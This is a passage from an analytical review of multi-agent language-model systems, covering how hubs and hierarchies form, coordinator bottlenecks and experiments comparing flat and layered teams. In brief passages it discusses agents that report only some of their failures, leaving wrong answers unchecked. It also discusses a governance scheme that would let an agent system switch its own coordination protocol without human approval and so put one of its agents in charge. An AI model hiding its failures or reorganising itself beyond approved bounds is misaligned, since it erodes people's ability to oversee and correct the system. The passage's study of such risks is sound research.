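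However, position only partly explains how far a disturbance spreads. *ValueFlow* (2026) used a simple formula to predict the spread from how many agents a disturbance could reach and how many other inputs those agents had. The formula explained only about 12% of the variation, and in star-shaped networks its predictions had a slight negative correlation with the results.

The last experiment reduced the favored role's advantage. Whenever an R agent, such as an Explainer, sent information to a B agent, such as a Verifier, the administrator subtracted a fixed amount β from each component of the link's weight, stopping at zero. As β grew, answers became modestly more truthful in the networks where the most prominent agents were not the most capable, and gradually less truthful in those where they were. The quality of debate answers followed the same pattern.

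From this, Zhang and Krishnamurthy conclude that designers should weaken preferential attachment in the first kind of network and strengthen it in the second, but they tested only weakening it. If weakening it hurts a network, strengthening it won't necessarily help, since the original level may already be close to the best one. The caption for this experiment also lists a single model for all agents, so it's again unclear what made the favored role more or less capable.

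### Is the result built into the experiment?

The administrator's rule gives more exposure to whichever type is ahead, but it can't sustain a gap by itself. The equal-treatment calculation shows that if agents treated Explainers and Verifiers alike, each type's share of the communication would drift towards half. The pitches and the targets' decisions must therefore determine which type stays ahead.

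The administrator's rule could account for much of the gap's size. Suppose that the agents' own choices send R an extra 4 percentage points of each step's communication. R would settle at 54% if every agent had equal exposure, but at 60% under the rule, which makes the gap two and a half times as large. The paper reports no runs without the rule. Its comparison with an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which links fall at random on a fixed set of agents, doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because early arrivals have an advantage in any growing network.

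The influence ratio has worse problems. The total sent equals the total received, so if R's ratio is above 1, B's must be below 1, and one type nearly always has the higher ratio. The definition of the glass-ceiling effect requires one type's ratio to be far smaller than the other's but sets no threshold. A type can also have a high ratio because it receives little. If R sends 10 units and receives 5 while B sends 90 and receives 95, R's ratio is 2 and B's is 0.95, even though B sends nine times as much as R.

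The ratio also suits some jobs better than others. An Explainer's job is to tell others things, while a Verifier's is to check what others say. A newsroom's fact-checkers would also have a low ratio, but that wouldn't be evidence of a glass ceiling. If a Verifier can stop a wrong answer from going out, it has more authority than the Explainer whose text it checks.

The targets also had little basis for judging ability. Their instructions were to favor the more reliable agent, judging by how persuasive, representative and confident its pitch was, and they had no record of its past answers. They did see model names, and "mini" or "Lite" in a name strongly suggests a weaker model, so the stronger models may have succeeded partly because of their names. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) found that agents in debates respond differently to an argument depending on whether it is labeled as their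 own or a peer's, and that removing the labels prevents this bias. A run without roles and model names in the prompts would show how much they matter here.

Finally, "stronger" in these experiments means larger or newer. That is a reasonable way to compare GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 mini in general, but it doesn't measure which model does better on these tasks. The paper describes the two types as balanced to have comparable initial correctness. *You're Hired* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that size can be an unreliable basis for choosing a team. When a language model routed each grade-school math problem to one of the four largest of 32 models, the team got 23.9% right, against an average of 49.6% for random teams. When the team members revised a shared draft instead, the largest models did slightly better than random teams, with 74.6% against 69.8%.

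### What other experiments support

The finding that a role can attract partners regardless of ability has the strongest support, because it also appears in an experiment without the administrator's rule or the influence ratio. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) told a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent that six potential partners were equally capable and differed only in personality, then had it choose one for a task. In 150 trials, the agent picked the conscientious partner 103 times, the open one 33 times and the neurotic one 14 times. It never picked the extraverted, agreeable or balanced one. The choice depended heavily on the task. The agent picked the open partner in every trial that called for creative ideas, so a mix of tasks could spread the work among several preferred partners.

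Agents that talk more also gain more influence over outcomes. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), agents negotiated a budget on behalf of personas with known preferences. Agents instructed to write long messages moved the final budget closer to what their persona wanted. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a decision after reading the views of five others, one of which argued for a wrong answer. The longer that argument was, the less accurate the decision became. Larger models were also more persuasive when they argued for wrong answers, so giving the most capable agents the most influence does not guarantee correct decisions.

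It is less certain that a role can outweigh a real difference in ability. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had pairs of models rate movie reviews, see each other's ratings, and then revise their own. When both were the same model, the one labeled a junior trainee moved its rating towards its partner's in 59% of trials, and the one labeled a senior expert did so in 24%. When a weaker model got the senior label, both moved about 75% of the time. The label canceled the stronger model's advantage but didn't make the weaker one more influential than its partner. This result may differ from the Gemini networks because Barkett's models could compare answers to the same question, while the Gemini agents had little more than a sales pitch to judge by.

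Theory supports the claim that concentration helps when it favors able agents and hurts otherwise. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle et al., 2026) treats a group's final answer as a weighted average of its members' initial beliefs, with weights that change from question to question. The group beats its best member if the gains from specialization and from averaging diverse beliefs exceed the loss from giving weight to the wrong agents. In the paper's experiments, the weight went mainly to agents more confident than the others. This works as long as confident agents are more often right, but if they are overconfident when wrong, a group with fixed weights can do better.

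An operator who wants to damp or boost a hub therefore has to know how good it is at the task. To find out, the operator has to test both the hub and the little-used agents on tasks with known answers, because neither the size of an agent's model nor how confidently it pitches itself shows how well it performs.

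## How layers of command form, and whether they help

A network with a single hub has only two levels, the hub and everyone else. Large human organizations have more, such as workers, managers and directors. Organization theory offers two well-known explanations for these layers, and neither requires anyone to give orders.

### Stable parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon asked why complex systems so often consist of parts within parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of 1,000 parts and often have to stop to answer the phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so an interruption undoes only the unit he is working on.

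Suppose the phone rings with probability p each time a watchmaker adds a part. To add n parts in a row without an interruption then takes, on average,

[1/(1 − p)ⁿ − 1] / p

attempts at adding a part. If p is 1%, a unit of ten takes 10.6 attempts. Hora needs 111 units per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), or about 1,170 attempts. Tempus needs about 2.3 million, so Hora is roughly 2,000 times as fast. Simon's own rougher calculation gave 4,000, and he warned against taking the number seriously when he applied the parable to biological evolution.

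The same arithmetic applies to a group of agents whose project takes 1,000 steps, if each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins all unfinished work. The group will finish if it tests and saves its work in small modules, but probably won't if it keeps everything in a single draft. Layers of this kind can therefore spread without anyone planning them, because the projects that have them survive.

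But Simon called any system of parts within parts a hierarchy, whether or not some parts command others. He used "formal hierarchy" for the special case where each part has a boss. Agents that save tested modules in a shared folder have a hierarchy in the broad sense even if none of them can tell another what to do. Simon also suggested finding the layers of a society by charting who talks to whom and looking for dense clusters. Doing this with agents' message logs would reveal teams but not who leads them.

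### Passing up the hard problems

The second explanation is that hierarchy saves workers from learning things they would rarely use. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, describes firms in which workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to specialists.

A simple version of the model shows how many workers one manager can support. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and solves a share F of them. The manager spends a fraction h of a day on each question. With n workers, n(1 − F) questions arrive each day and take up hn(1 − F) of the manager's day. The manager's time runs out when this equals 1, which gives

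n = 1/(h(1 − F))

This is the manager's span of control, the number of subordinates who report to one boss. If a question takes a tenth of a day, workers who solve 50% of their problems allow 20 workers per manager, and workers who solve 80% allow 50:

| Share of problems workers solve | Span if h = 0.1 | Span if h = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 100 |
| 80% | 50 | 250 |
| 95% | 200 | 1,000 |

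These are upper limits, because questions arrive irregularly and would pile up in front of a manager with no time to spare.

A third layer follows from the same reasoning. With h = 0.1, 1,000 workers who solve half their problems need 50 managers. If workers and managers together solve 90%, the remaining 100 problems a day take up the time of 10 directors. If the workers improve enough to solve 80% on their own, they need only 20 managers, but they still need 10 directors if the hardest tenth of the problems remains too hard for both lower layers.

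As agents improve, networks should therefore become flatter if nothing else changes. However, operators choose how capable their worker agents are. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) describes how people of different skill levels form such hierarchies, and the published version (2006) finds that low-skilled workers then learn relatively less than they would on their own. An operator might similarly put a cheap model in the worker roles because a stronger one is available for the hard cases. That would keep F low, and the layers in place, even as the best models improve.

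The formula also assumes that workers recognize the problems they can't solve. Suppose they solve 80% of their problems but notice only half of their failures. The manager then receives 10% of the problems instead of 20%, and its span rises from 50 to 100. A tenth of the organization's answers are now wrong and unchecked, even though the wider span makes it look flat and efficient.

A manager also has to know something the workers don't. If every agent runs on the same model with the same information, a manager will usually fail at the same problems as its workers. It can still be useful if it has better tools, more context or permissions that the workers lack.

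Garicano's hierarchy is useful when it is hard to find out who can solve a problem. If a registry directed an agent to the right specialist, the agent wouldn't need a manager to find one. Better ways to find specialists could therefore remove layers, though they might also turn some specialists into hubs.

Some evidence from human organizations supports the theory. Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, fitted a model of this kind to data on US lawyers and estimated that working in hierarchies raises the industry's production by at least 30%. But the manager in this theory answers questions and doesn't need the power to command. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg point out that a market for consulting or referrals could produce the same division of work as a firm. Neither theory explains why an agent would follow another's decisions, so that question needs experiments.

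### Leaders in a team that pushes a box

*Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such experiment, in which three agents learned by trial and error to push a box past obstacles to a target. The agents were small neural networks, not language models. They earned points for pushing the box, bringing it closer to the target and reaching the target, and lost points for collisions and for leaving the area. The scoring did not reward leading or following.

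Each agent could observe the positions and speeds of the other two. Chen and colleagues calculated how much an agent's action would change if another agent's state changed slightly. An agent's dependency value is its total influence on the others minus their total influence on it. If agent 2 reacts to agent 1 with a strength of 0.6, and agent 1 reacts to agent 2 with a strength of 0.2, this pair adds 0.4 to agent 1's value and subtracts 0.4 from agent 2's.

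In one task, the team had to move a box up through a gap between two obstacles and then left. Agent 1, which started directly behind the box, had the highest value for the first 12 of the 50 steps. Agent 2, which started on the right, had the highest value for the next 26, while the team steered the box through the gap and to the left. Agent 1 then led again until the end. When the target was on the right, agent 3, which started on the left, led the middle phase instead.

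The pattern also depended on the networks' random starting values before training. Chen and colleagues tried six sets of values for each task. In the task with the target on the left, agent 1 led throughout in three cases, and leadership changed hands in the other three. The same task and rewards can therefore produce either a permanent leader or a rotating one, so someone who saw only one trained team could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the task.

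"Leader" may not be the right word. The three values always add up to zero, so one agent must have the highest value unless all three are exactly equal, and the method counts any difference as a hierarchy. An agent can also react strongly to another because it is avoiding a collision, which would lose it points. The agents had finished training before these runs, so changes of leader within a run must come from the situation, although Chen and colleagues partly attribute them to the agents' "effort", by which they mean learning.

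Chen and colleagues note that their results may not apply to agents with different goals. Such agents can form harsher hierarchies. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes trained agents with partly conflicting interests that developed a pecking order and passed it on to newcomers.

### Authority in a simulated village

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for authority among language-model agents. Their simulation, CAREB-MAS, is a village of 18 agents, none of which holds a formal office. Two clans have six members each, and the other six agents have no family. The sociologist Fei Xiaotong described a pattern in rural China in which obligations weaken with social distance, and the researchers wanted to see whether it would appear without the agents being instructed to follow it.

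The village produces three goods over 30 rounds. In each round, the agents form communities with those they feel close to, make speeches and propose who should do which work. Each agent then decides how to spend its time, and the community pools and shares out what its members produce. The agents don't vote on proposals and can't enforce them. Ji and colleagues measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of authority than a count of messages.

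In Ji and colleagues' simulation, authority remained unequal throughout. The best predictor of an agent's authority was how many proposals it made. An agent one standard deviation above average in proposals was 0.82 standard deviations above average in authority when all groups had the same skills, and 0.78 when each group had its own specialty. How much an agent communicated, how well off it was and how strongly others identified with it did not reliably predict authority once the analysis accounted for proposals. The agents that did most of the coordination work were not the ones with lasting authority.

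However, the link between proposals and authority may partly reflect the number of proposals. An agent that makes twice as many has twice as many chances of adoption, even if others like its ideas no better than anyone else's. Still, making many proposals is one way to gain authority without being appointed. A group needs a plan, and an agent that always suggests one may end up setting the agenda.

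The role of family is less certain. In the main analysis, where agents had equal skills, an agent gained authority if it was in a clan and others also identified with it. In a later comparison of three models, this combined effect was significant at the 10% level for GPT-4o mini but not for DeepSeek-V3, the model used in the main analysis, or for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Much of the authority also depended on the modules for emotion, moral judgment and social identity that Ji and colleagues built into each agent. When they removed these modules, the average level of authority fell by 39% with Gemini and by 70% with the other two models. The figures for those two models are identical to the third decimal on several measures, which looks like a copying error. If the drop is real, ordinary work agents, which don't have such modules, may be much less inclined to follow one another.

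### A fixed order against an appointed coordinator

Box-pushing and village life are some way from office work. Dochkina tested command structures on tasks such as security reviews and planning, in more than 20,000 runs with eight models and between 4 and 256 agents. The main comparison was between the four arrangements from the first section, which Dochkina calls protocols:

| Protocol | Who decides the roles | What an agent sees first | Quality, pilot | Quality, larger test |
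|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One appointed agent | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Each agent, in a fixed order | The finished work of earlier agents | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | Each agent, after an exchange of intentions | What the others intend to do | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | Each agent, all at once | Roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 | – |

The pilot used eight agents running on GPT-4.1 mini. Some of its tasks had several dependent phases, and others involved a conflict, such as a chief executive, the legal department and a finance chief competing for the same resources. The larger test used 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and included only the multi-phase tasks.

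A language model graded each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and the quality score is the total divided by 16. The Sequential teams' score of 0.875 equals 14 points out of 16, while the Coordinator teams averaged 12.3 points. Sequential also beat Coordinator by about 12% with two open models, scoring 0.829 against 0.738 with DeepSeek v3.2 and 0.800 against 0.713 with GLM-5.

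Full autonomy did worst. In the pilot, the Shared protocol scored 0.503, while Sequential scored 0.724, or 44% higher. Agents under Shared couldn't see one another's choices, so they duplicated work. Appointing a coordinator avoided this and did clearly better than Broadcast or Shared. Dochkina concludes that a little imposed structure combined with free choice of roles is better than either full control or full autonomy.

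The comparison doesn't show that free choice of roles helped, because the protocols also differ in what agents can see. A Sequential agent reads finished work and can correct or extend it, whereas agents under a coordinator work in parallel without seeing one another's results. Separating the two effects would require a team whose coordinator assigns the roles but whose agents work in order, each reading what came before. Such a team might do just as well as the Sequential one.

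The winning protocol isn't fully self-organized either, since the experimenter set the order in which the agents act. Agents later in the line can react to more of the others than earlier ones can. The protocol is also slow because each agent has to wait for all those before it.

### How deep the networks grew

The chains of dependence between agents were short. Hierarchy depth rose only from 1.0 in groups of 4 agents to 2.0 in groups of 64. In separate runs where agents' skill profiles changed with experience, depth stayed at 1.0 for every group size.

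Dochkina also reports depth for four levels of difficulty, using groups of 32 and 64 agents on GPT-4.1 mini:

| Task level | Average depth | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1: one field, a few steps | 1.22 | 0.986 |
| 2: two fields | 1.06 | 0.992 |
| 3: several dependent phases | 1.30 | 0.948 |
| 4: conflicting interests | 1.56 | 0.614 |

Dochkina describes this as a hierarchy that deepens as tasks get harder, but depth fell from the first level to the second. Even at the fourth level, where depth averaged 1.56, only about half the runs had a second link, if none had more than two. The table isn't enough to tell whether the extra depth helped, because the tasks with the deepest chains were also the hardest.

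These chains show dependence rather than obedience, and they didn't become a fixed hierarchy. Across all tasks, groups of 8 agents invented 5,006 different role names, and agents generally took a new role for each task. An agent that leads one task and then forgets it doesn't gain lasting authority, though memory of past work could plausibly create lasting positions. In the runs with skill profiles, Dochkina reports that roles became more stable in larger groups, with a stability index of 0.750 for 4 agents and 0.906 for 64. But the same two figures, rounded to 75% and 91%, appear elsewhere in the paper as the share of unique roles, so it's unclear what they measure.

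Larger groups did not produce better work. Scores were 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, a difference well within chance (p = 0.61). All of these runs used the easiest tasks, where scores were already near the maximum, and about 45% of the agents were idle in the largest groups. A security review of three to five steps doesn't need 256 agents, so the test can't show how a group that size would organize itself for work that needs that many. The abstract describes the scaling as sub-linear, but according to the discussion, cost rose 4.6 times from 64 to 256 agents, more than the fourfold increase in agents.

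### Losing a hub, and the weaker models

Dochkina also removed agents from groups of 32. Quality recovered within one round, whether the removed agent was a hub or chosen at random. It recovered equally fast when a different model replaced the one running a quarter of the agents.

The hub result is weaker than it sounds, because every agent in these groups had a link to every other agent. No agent had more links than the rest, and removing one didn't disconnect the others, as removing the center of a star-shaped network would. The paper also states that larger groups adapt better because a figure rose from 0.7 to 3.0. It calls this figure both an adaptation speed and an adaptation time, and a rise in adaptation time would mean slower adaptation.

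Another test compared free roles with fixed roles in groups of eight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with free roles (0.594 against 0.574), while GLM-5 did worse (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina infers that agents below a capability threshold need fixed structure. Models above it can judge their own competence, reason through many steps and follow a protocol precisely.

Two models are too few to locate a threshold, and Claude's gain was only about a third of a point out of 16. GLM-5 also did better under the Sequential protocol, which has free roles, than under a coordinator. So a model that does badly with free roles under one protocol may do well with them under another. The evidence on self-judgment is also mixed. Claude's agents sat out 8.6% of the time and GLM-5's 0.8%, but the paper states that models below the threshold sit out too often.

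All the scores in these experiments come from language models, which may rate longer answers higher, and all the tasks are synthetic. Dochkina lists both as limitations and plans to have people rate 50 to 100 of the solutions.

Dochkina builds on these results to propose a three-ring scheme for governing organizations of agents. Only humans may change the innermost ring, which contains the mission, the values and each agent's right to sit out a task. In the second, which covers metrics, governance and audits, the system proposes changes and humans approve them. In the third, the system can change its coordination settings by itself and test which ones work best.

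Nobody has tested this proposal in operation, and the third ring may be too permissive. Dochkina's own results show that the coordination protocol can greatly affect quality. The protocol also determines which agent, if any, assigns the others' roles, so a system that could switch from Sequential to Coordinator without approval could put one of its own agents in charge. Moving such changes to the second ring would prevent this.

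### A manager with the power to send work back

A coordinator that only assigns roles has limited authority once the work starts. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, September 2026) tested the stronger power to reject a worker's output and require a revision. Teams wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops, based on product listings and customer reviews. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager.

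Two teams reported on each laptop, with the same models in the same roles. In the flat team, the manager passed work along and could only comment on it. In the hierarchical team, the manager could return work at most twice. Almost everything else was the same, so this tests the effect of authority more cleanly than a comparison of whole systems would.

A panel of five language models rated the flat teams' reports slightly higher than the hierarchical teams' for usefulness (4.72 against 4.62 out of 5, p = 0.009) and, by a similar margin, for clarity (p = 0.030). The clarity result depends on which models are on the panel. The hierarchical teams also used 51.5% more tokens. When two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which was which, they chose the flat team's report in 21 of the 39 cases where they had a preference. One of them mostly preferred the flat reports and the other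 mostly the hierarchical ones.

The manager's power to send drafts back led to reports with more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". The hierarchical writer's first draft was statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's report in length, vocabulary and hedging. In a typical revision, the writer kept 88% of the text but added about two hedging words per 1,000. The final hierarchical reports contained 53% more hedging than the flat ones. In the 11 runs where the manager never sent anything back, the hierarchical reports were no worse than the flat ones.

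Agachan and colleagues think that the writer complied without reconsidering its analysis. The writer faced no penalty for ignoring the manager, so the compliance must have come from the model itself. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* also lists deference to authority among the failures that arise in groups of agents. But hedging isn't always a flaw, since a cautious claim may be more accurate than a bold one. The judges scored only the final reports, so the drafts show that revision added hedging but not whether it made the reports worse.

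Agachan and colleagues recommend that a manager have this power only where it can verify the work, for example when a tool has flagged a false claim. The advice is sensible, but their experiment tests only managers that offer opinions. The laptops' technical specifications were easy to check, and 85 of the 86 reports got all of them right, so a manager had almost no specification errors to correct.

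### A company of agents

A third study, *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), favors hierarchy. It organizes agents in three layers, like a company. In the first layer, three executives decide which skills a question requires and how much effort to spend on it. In the second, a drafter writes an answer, with help from a reviewer and a specialist if needed. The third layer prepares the final answer and checks its format. In the flat version, seven of these agents discuss the question as equals for up to three rounds.

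The researchers used three sets of questions. MuSiQue requires facts from several paragraphs, MuSR consists of long stories such as murder mysteries, and SQuAD 2.0 asks about a passage that may not contain the answer. Scores are out of 100:

| Questions | Model | Single agent | Flat team | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GPT-5 mini | 51.3 | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| MuSiQue | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
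| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 14.6 | 32.6 |
| MuSR | GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 |
| MuSR | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 | 69.0 | 59.5 |
| MuSR | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 37.4 | 34.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-5 mini | 31.3 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-OSS-120B | 26.6 | 31.1 | 63.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 28.2 | 44.8 |

The layered company outperformed the flat team in seven of the nine comparisons and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens. The flat team did better on MuSR with two of the three models.

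A large part of the layered company's advantage on SQuAD 2.0 comes from declining to answer questions that have no answer. The single agents never declined these questions, and the flat teams declined at most 3% of them. The layered company declined 19% to 37% in its standard setting. If about half the questions in the sample had no answer, this would account for about 18 of the 32 points that the layered company gained over the flat team with GPT-OSS-120B. Telling a single agent to decline unless the passage supports an answer might achieve some of the same gain without layers.

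The flat team was also a weak baseline. With GPT-5 mini, it did slightly worse than a single agent on two of the three sets, despite using at least ten times as many tokens.

### Why the verdicts differ

A flat team means different things in the three studies. In Agachan and colleagues' experiment, it is an orderly pipeline, and hierarchy raised the token count by adding rounds of revision. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it is an open discussion among seven agents, and hierarchy lowered the token count by cutting the discussion short. Dochkina's Sequential protocol has no boss but has a strict order, so it is more like Agachan and colleagues' flat team than Wang and colleagues'. Teams with a fixed order of work and no boss did well in both studies that tested them. Groups of equals with no order did badly in Dochkina's pilot and in most of Wang and colleagues' tests.

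Agachan and colleagues suggest that hierarchy helps when answers are easy to check and harms open-ended work. That fits the SQuAD 2.0 results, because a reviewer can look for the answer in the passage. It fits the MuSR results less well, because every MuSR question has one right answer, yet the flat team did better with two models. This may be because a reviewer can't confirm who committed a murder without solving the case again. If so, the benefit of hierarchy depends on whether checking an answer is easier than finding it, not on whether a right answer exists.

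None of these experiments tested the conditions under which Garicano's theory predicts a benefit. Dochkina's coordinator and Wang and colleagues' executives ran on the same model as the agents below them, and Agachan and colleagues assigned models to roles at random. The managers therefore had no systematic advantage in knowledge, and they didn't wait for workers to bring them problems the workers couldn't solve. A fair test of the theory would put a strong model above cheap ones, let the workers decide which problems to send up, and compare the results with those of a single strong agent on the same budget.

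In all three cases, researchers also decided in advance whether there would be a manager and what it could do. The results are therefore evidence about whether a designed hierarchy improves the work, but not about whether agents left to themselves would build one. Agents did build one on their own in an OpenAI test in July 2026.

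## Where work piles up and what happens when a hub fails

A coordinator shortens the search for the agent needed for a task. If every agent in a group of 100 is linked to it, any agent can reach any other in two steps, and only the coordinator needs to know who does what. But all the traffic passes through one agent with limited capacity, and the whole group depends on it to keep running and to be right.

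### The queue in front of a coordinator

Suppose that a coordinator can handle μ requests an hour and that λ requests an hour arrive. In the simplest model of a queue with a single server, the average time from a request's arrival to its answer is

1/(μ − λ)

For example, take a coordinator that can handle 60 requests an hour and workers that each send it 5:

| Workers | Requests per hour | Average time to an answer | Average number waiting or in progress |
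|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 1.5 minutes | 0.5 |
| 8 | 40 | 3 minutes | 2 |
| 11 | 55 | 12 minutes | 11 |
| 12 | 60 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 8 workers to 11 increases requests by 38% but makes each answer take four times as long. With 12 workers, the coordinator has exactly enough capacity for the average load, but requests arrive unevenly, and it can't work ahead when idle.

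The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at random, that handling times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, and that the coordinator handles one request at a time. Waits get longer if many workers finish a step together and report at once. The formula also assumes that workers keep sending requests at the same rate however long the queue is. If each worker instead stops until it gets its answer, the queue can never hold more than one request per worker. The coordinator is still the bottleneck, but it shows up as idle workers rather than a growing backlog.

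An operator can copy a software coordinator but not a human manager. If two copies split the requests from 12 workers at random, each gets 30 an hour, and the average time to an answer is 2 minutes. This works well when the copies can answer independently. If an answer depends on earlier decisions, such as how much of a budget is left, the copies need a shared record and have to take turns updating it. If each update takes 20 seconds, the copies can handle at most 180 requests an hour in total, so they can support fewer than 36 workers, no matter how many copies the operator adds.

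### The context window as a second limit

A language model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. If 8 workers together send a coordinator 40 requests an hour and each request adds 2,500 tokens, the coordinator takes in 100,000 tokens an hour and fills a million-token window in ten hours. A queue shrinks when traffic slows, but the context stays full until the coordinator drops or summarizes something, and it may drop something it needs later.

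A common software practice adds to the load. *Token Coherence* (2026) reports that in every framework examined, after any change to a shared file, the coordinator puts the whole new version into the next prompt of every agent that might need it. With ten agents and a 20,000-token file, correcting one word therefore uses 200,000 tokens.

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built four multi-agent systems coordinated by GPT-4o, for research, coding, web browsing and document retrieval, and classified their failures by hand. On average, 67.7% of the failures were planning or routing errors by the coordinator, ranging from 63.8% in web browsing to 79.0% in retrieval. The coordinator often lost track of the task, then repeated steps or stopped too early. The workers can rarely correct this because, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*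 (2025) points out, they generally don't see the whole task.

The 67.7% probably overstates the coordinator's share. When a worker makes a mistake, the coordinator has to notice it and plan around it, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this shifts some of the workers' failures onto the coordinator.

They also tried to model how accumulated text affects a coordinator that chooses among seven workers. They measured its uncertainty at each step as entropy, which is 0 when it is sure of one worker and 2.8 bits when all seven are equally likely. Their equation for the entropy after t steps is

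A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term is a wave that dies out as the team solves the task. The second grows with the accumulated text, and β measures how sensitive the coordinator is to that text. Fitted values of β ranged from 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.37 for DeepSeek-V3.1. But the equation has six adjustable constants, and Zhu and colleagues fitted it over six steps, so a close fit is weak evidence that the equation is right.

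Their experiments with different kinds of text are more informative. When they replaced the workers' reports with clean, correct ones, β fell from 0.47 to 0.16. In tasks made up of calls to software interfaces, which return short, structured replies, β was 0.01. This suggests that short, accurate reports make a coordinator's job easier. However, deliberately adding noise also lowered β, to 0.32, so β isn't a reliable measure of overload.

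More reasoning didn't help either. GPT-5 got 30.2% of steps right with low reasoning effort and 25.1% with high effort, and the low setting used about 69% fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues think a model's own reasoning crowds out the workers' reports. The lower score could also be an effect of the test. They built each task backwards from a known solution and put checks along that path, so a coordinator that thought of another route might have lost marks.

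### When a star stops being the best shape

If one hub is too busy, the network may need a different shape. Guimerà, Díaz-Guilera and colleagues (2002), in *Optimal network topologies for local search with congestion*, modeled a network of S members that each send ρ messages per time step to random addressees. Every member has a queue like the coordinator's and can pass on an average of one message per step. It delivers a message directly if it has a link to the addressee, and otherwise passes it to a random neighbor. The network becomes congested when ρ exceeds

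(S − 1)/B*

where B* is the betweenness of the busiest member, counted along the routes that messages actually take. In a star with 32 members, B* is 31 × 31 = 961, so the limit is 31/961, or one message per member every 31 steps.

Guimerà and colleagues then had a computer rewire networks of 32 members, with a fixed number of links, to find the shape with the shortest average delivery time. Below a certain level of traffic, the best network resembled a star. Above it, all members of the best network had about the same number of links and the same betweenness. They found no traffic level at which anything in between was best. A follow-up, *Search and Congestion in Complex Networks*, explains that a network that is almost a star still has an overloaded center but is much worse for search than a true star. Only a fully even network avoids enough congestion to make up for its longer routes.

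This result depends on members knowing only their neighbors, so it may not apply to agents that use a registry. The model also routes messages without avoiding busy members, which Guimerà and colleagues call the worst case. Agents that favor fast replies, like the customers' agents in the simulated market, might stop using an overloaded hub before the network becomes congested.

An organization can also keep its hierarchy and add shortcuts. In *Information exchange and the robustness of organizational networks*, Dodds, Watts and Sabel (2003) started with a hierarchy of about 3,900 members in six levels, with five subordinates per superior. Messages travel up until they reach a direct or indirect superior of the addressee, so the top ranks carry most of the traffic between divisions. The researchers added links in several patterns: at random, within teams, between divisions, among the top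 ranks, or at every level but more densely near the top, which they call multiscale.

Multiscale links relieved the busiest member most reliably. Nearly all of the relief came from the first 3,900 or so links, about one per member, out of more than seven million possible. In a test where every member had the same fixed capacity, a multiscale organization could grow to about 9,300 members before anyone was overloaded. The limit was 5,500 with links among the top ranks and 1,800 with links within teams. But when members only needed to talk to their own teams, the pattern of links made no difference, so links across teams are useful only if the work crosses team boundaries.

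### What coordination costs a team of language models

These models put no penalty on extra links, but language-model agents use tokens on every message they write or read. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured this token use in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team layout. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web browsing, software repair and planning in Minecraft. All layouts had the same prompts, tools and token budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per run.

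| Layout | Whom agents talk to | Turns per run | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Nobody; a program joins their answers | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | All other agents | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Centralized | Only the coordinator | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | The coordinator and some other agents | 44.3 | 45.2% |

Kim and colleagues put the coordination overhead at 58% for independent agents, 285% for centralized teams and 515% for hybrid ones. These percentages match the extra turns each took compared with a single agent, so a centralized team took, on average, almost four times as many turns to do equally well.

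Results varied widely by task, which the averages don't show. In financial analysis, centralized teams scored 0.631 against 0.349 for single agents, because workers could study news, company filings and operations in parallel. In Minecraft planning, centralized teams scored only 0.282, against 0.568 for single agents. In one example, a single agent crafted an object in three turns. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the object, though only the crafting needed an agent.

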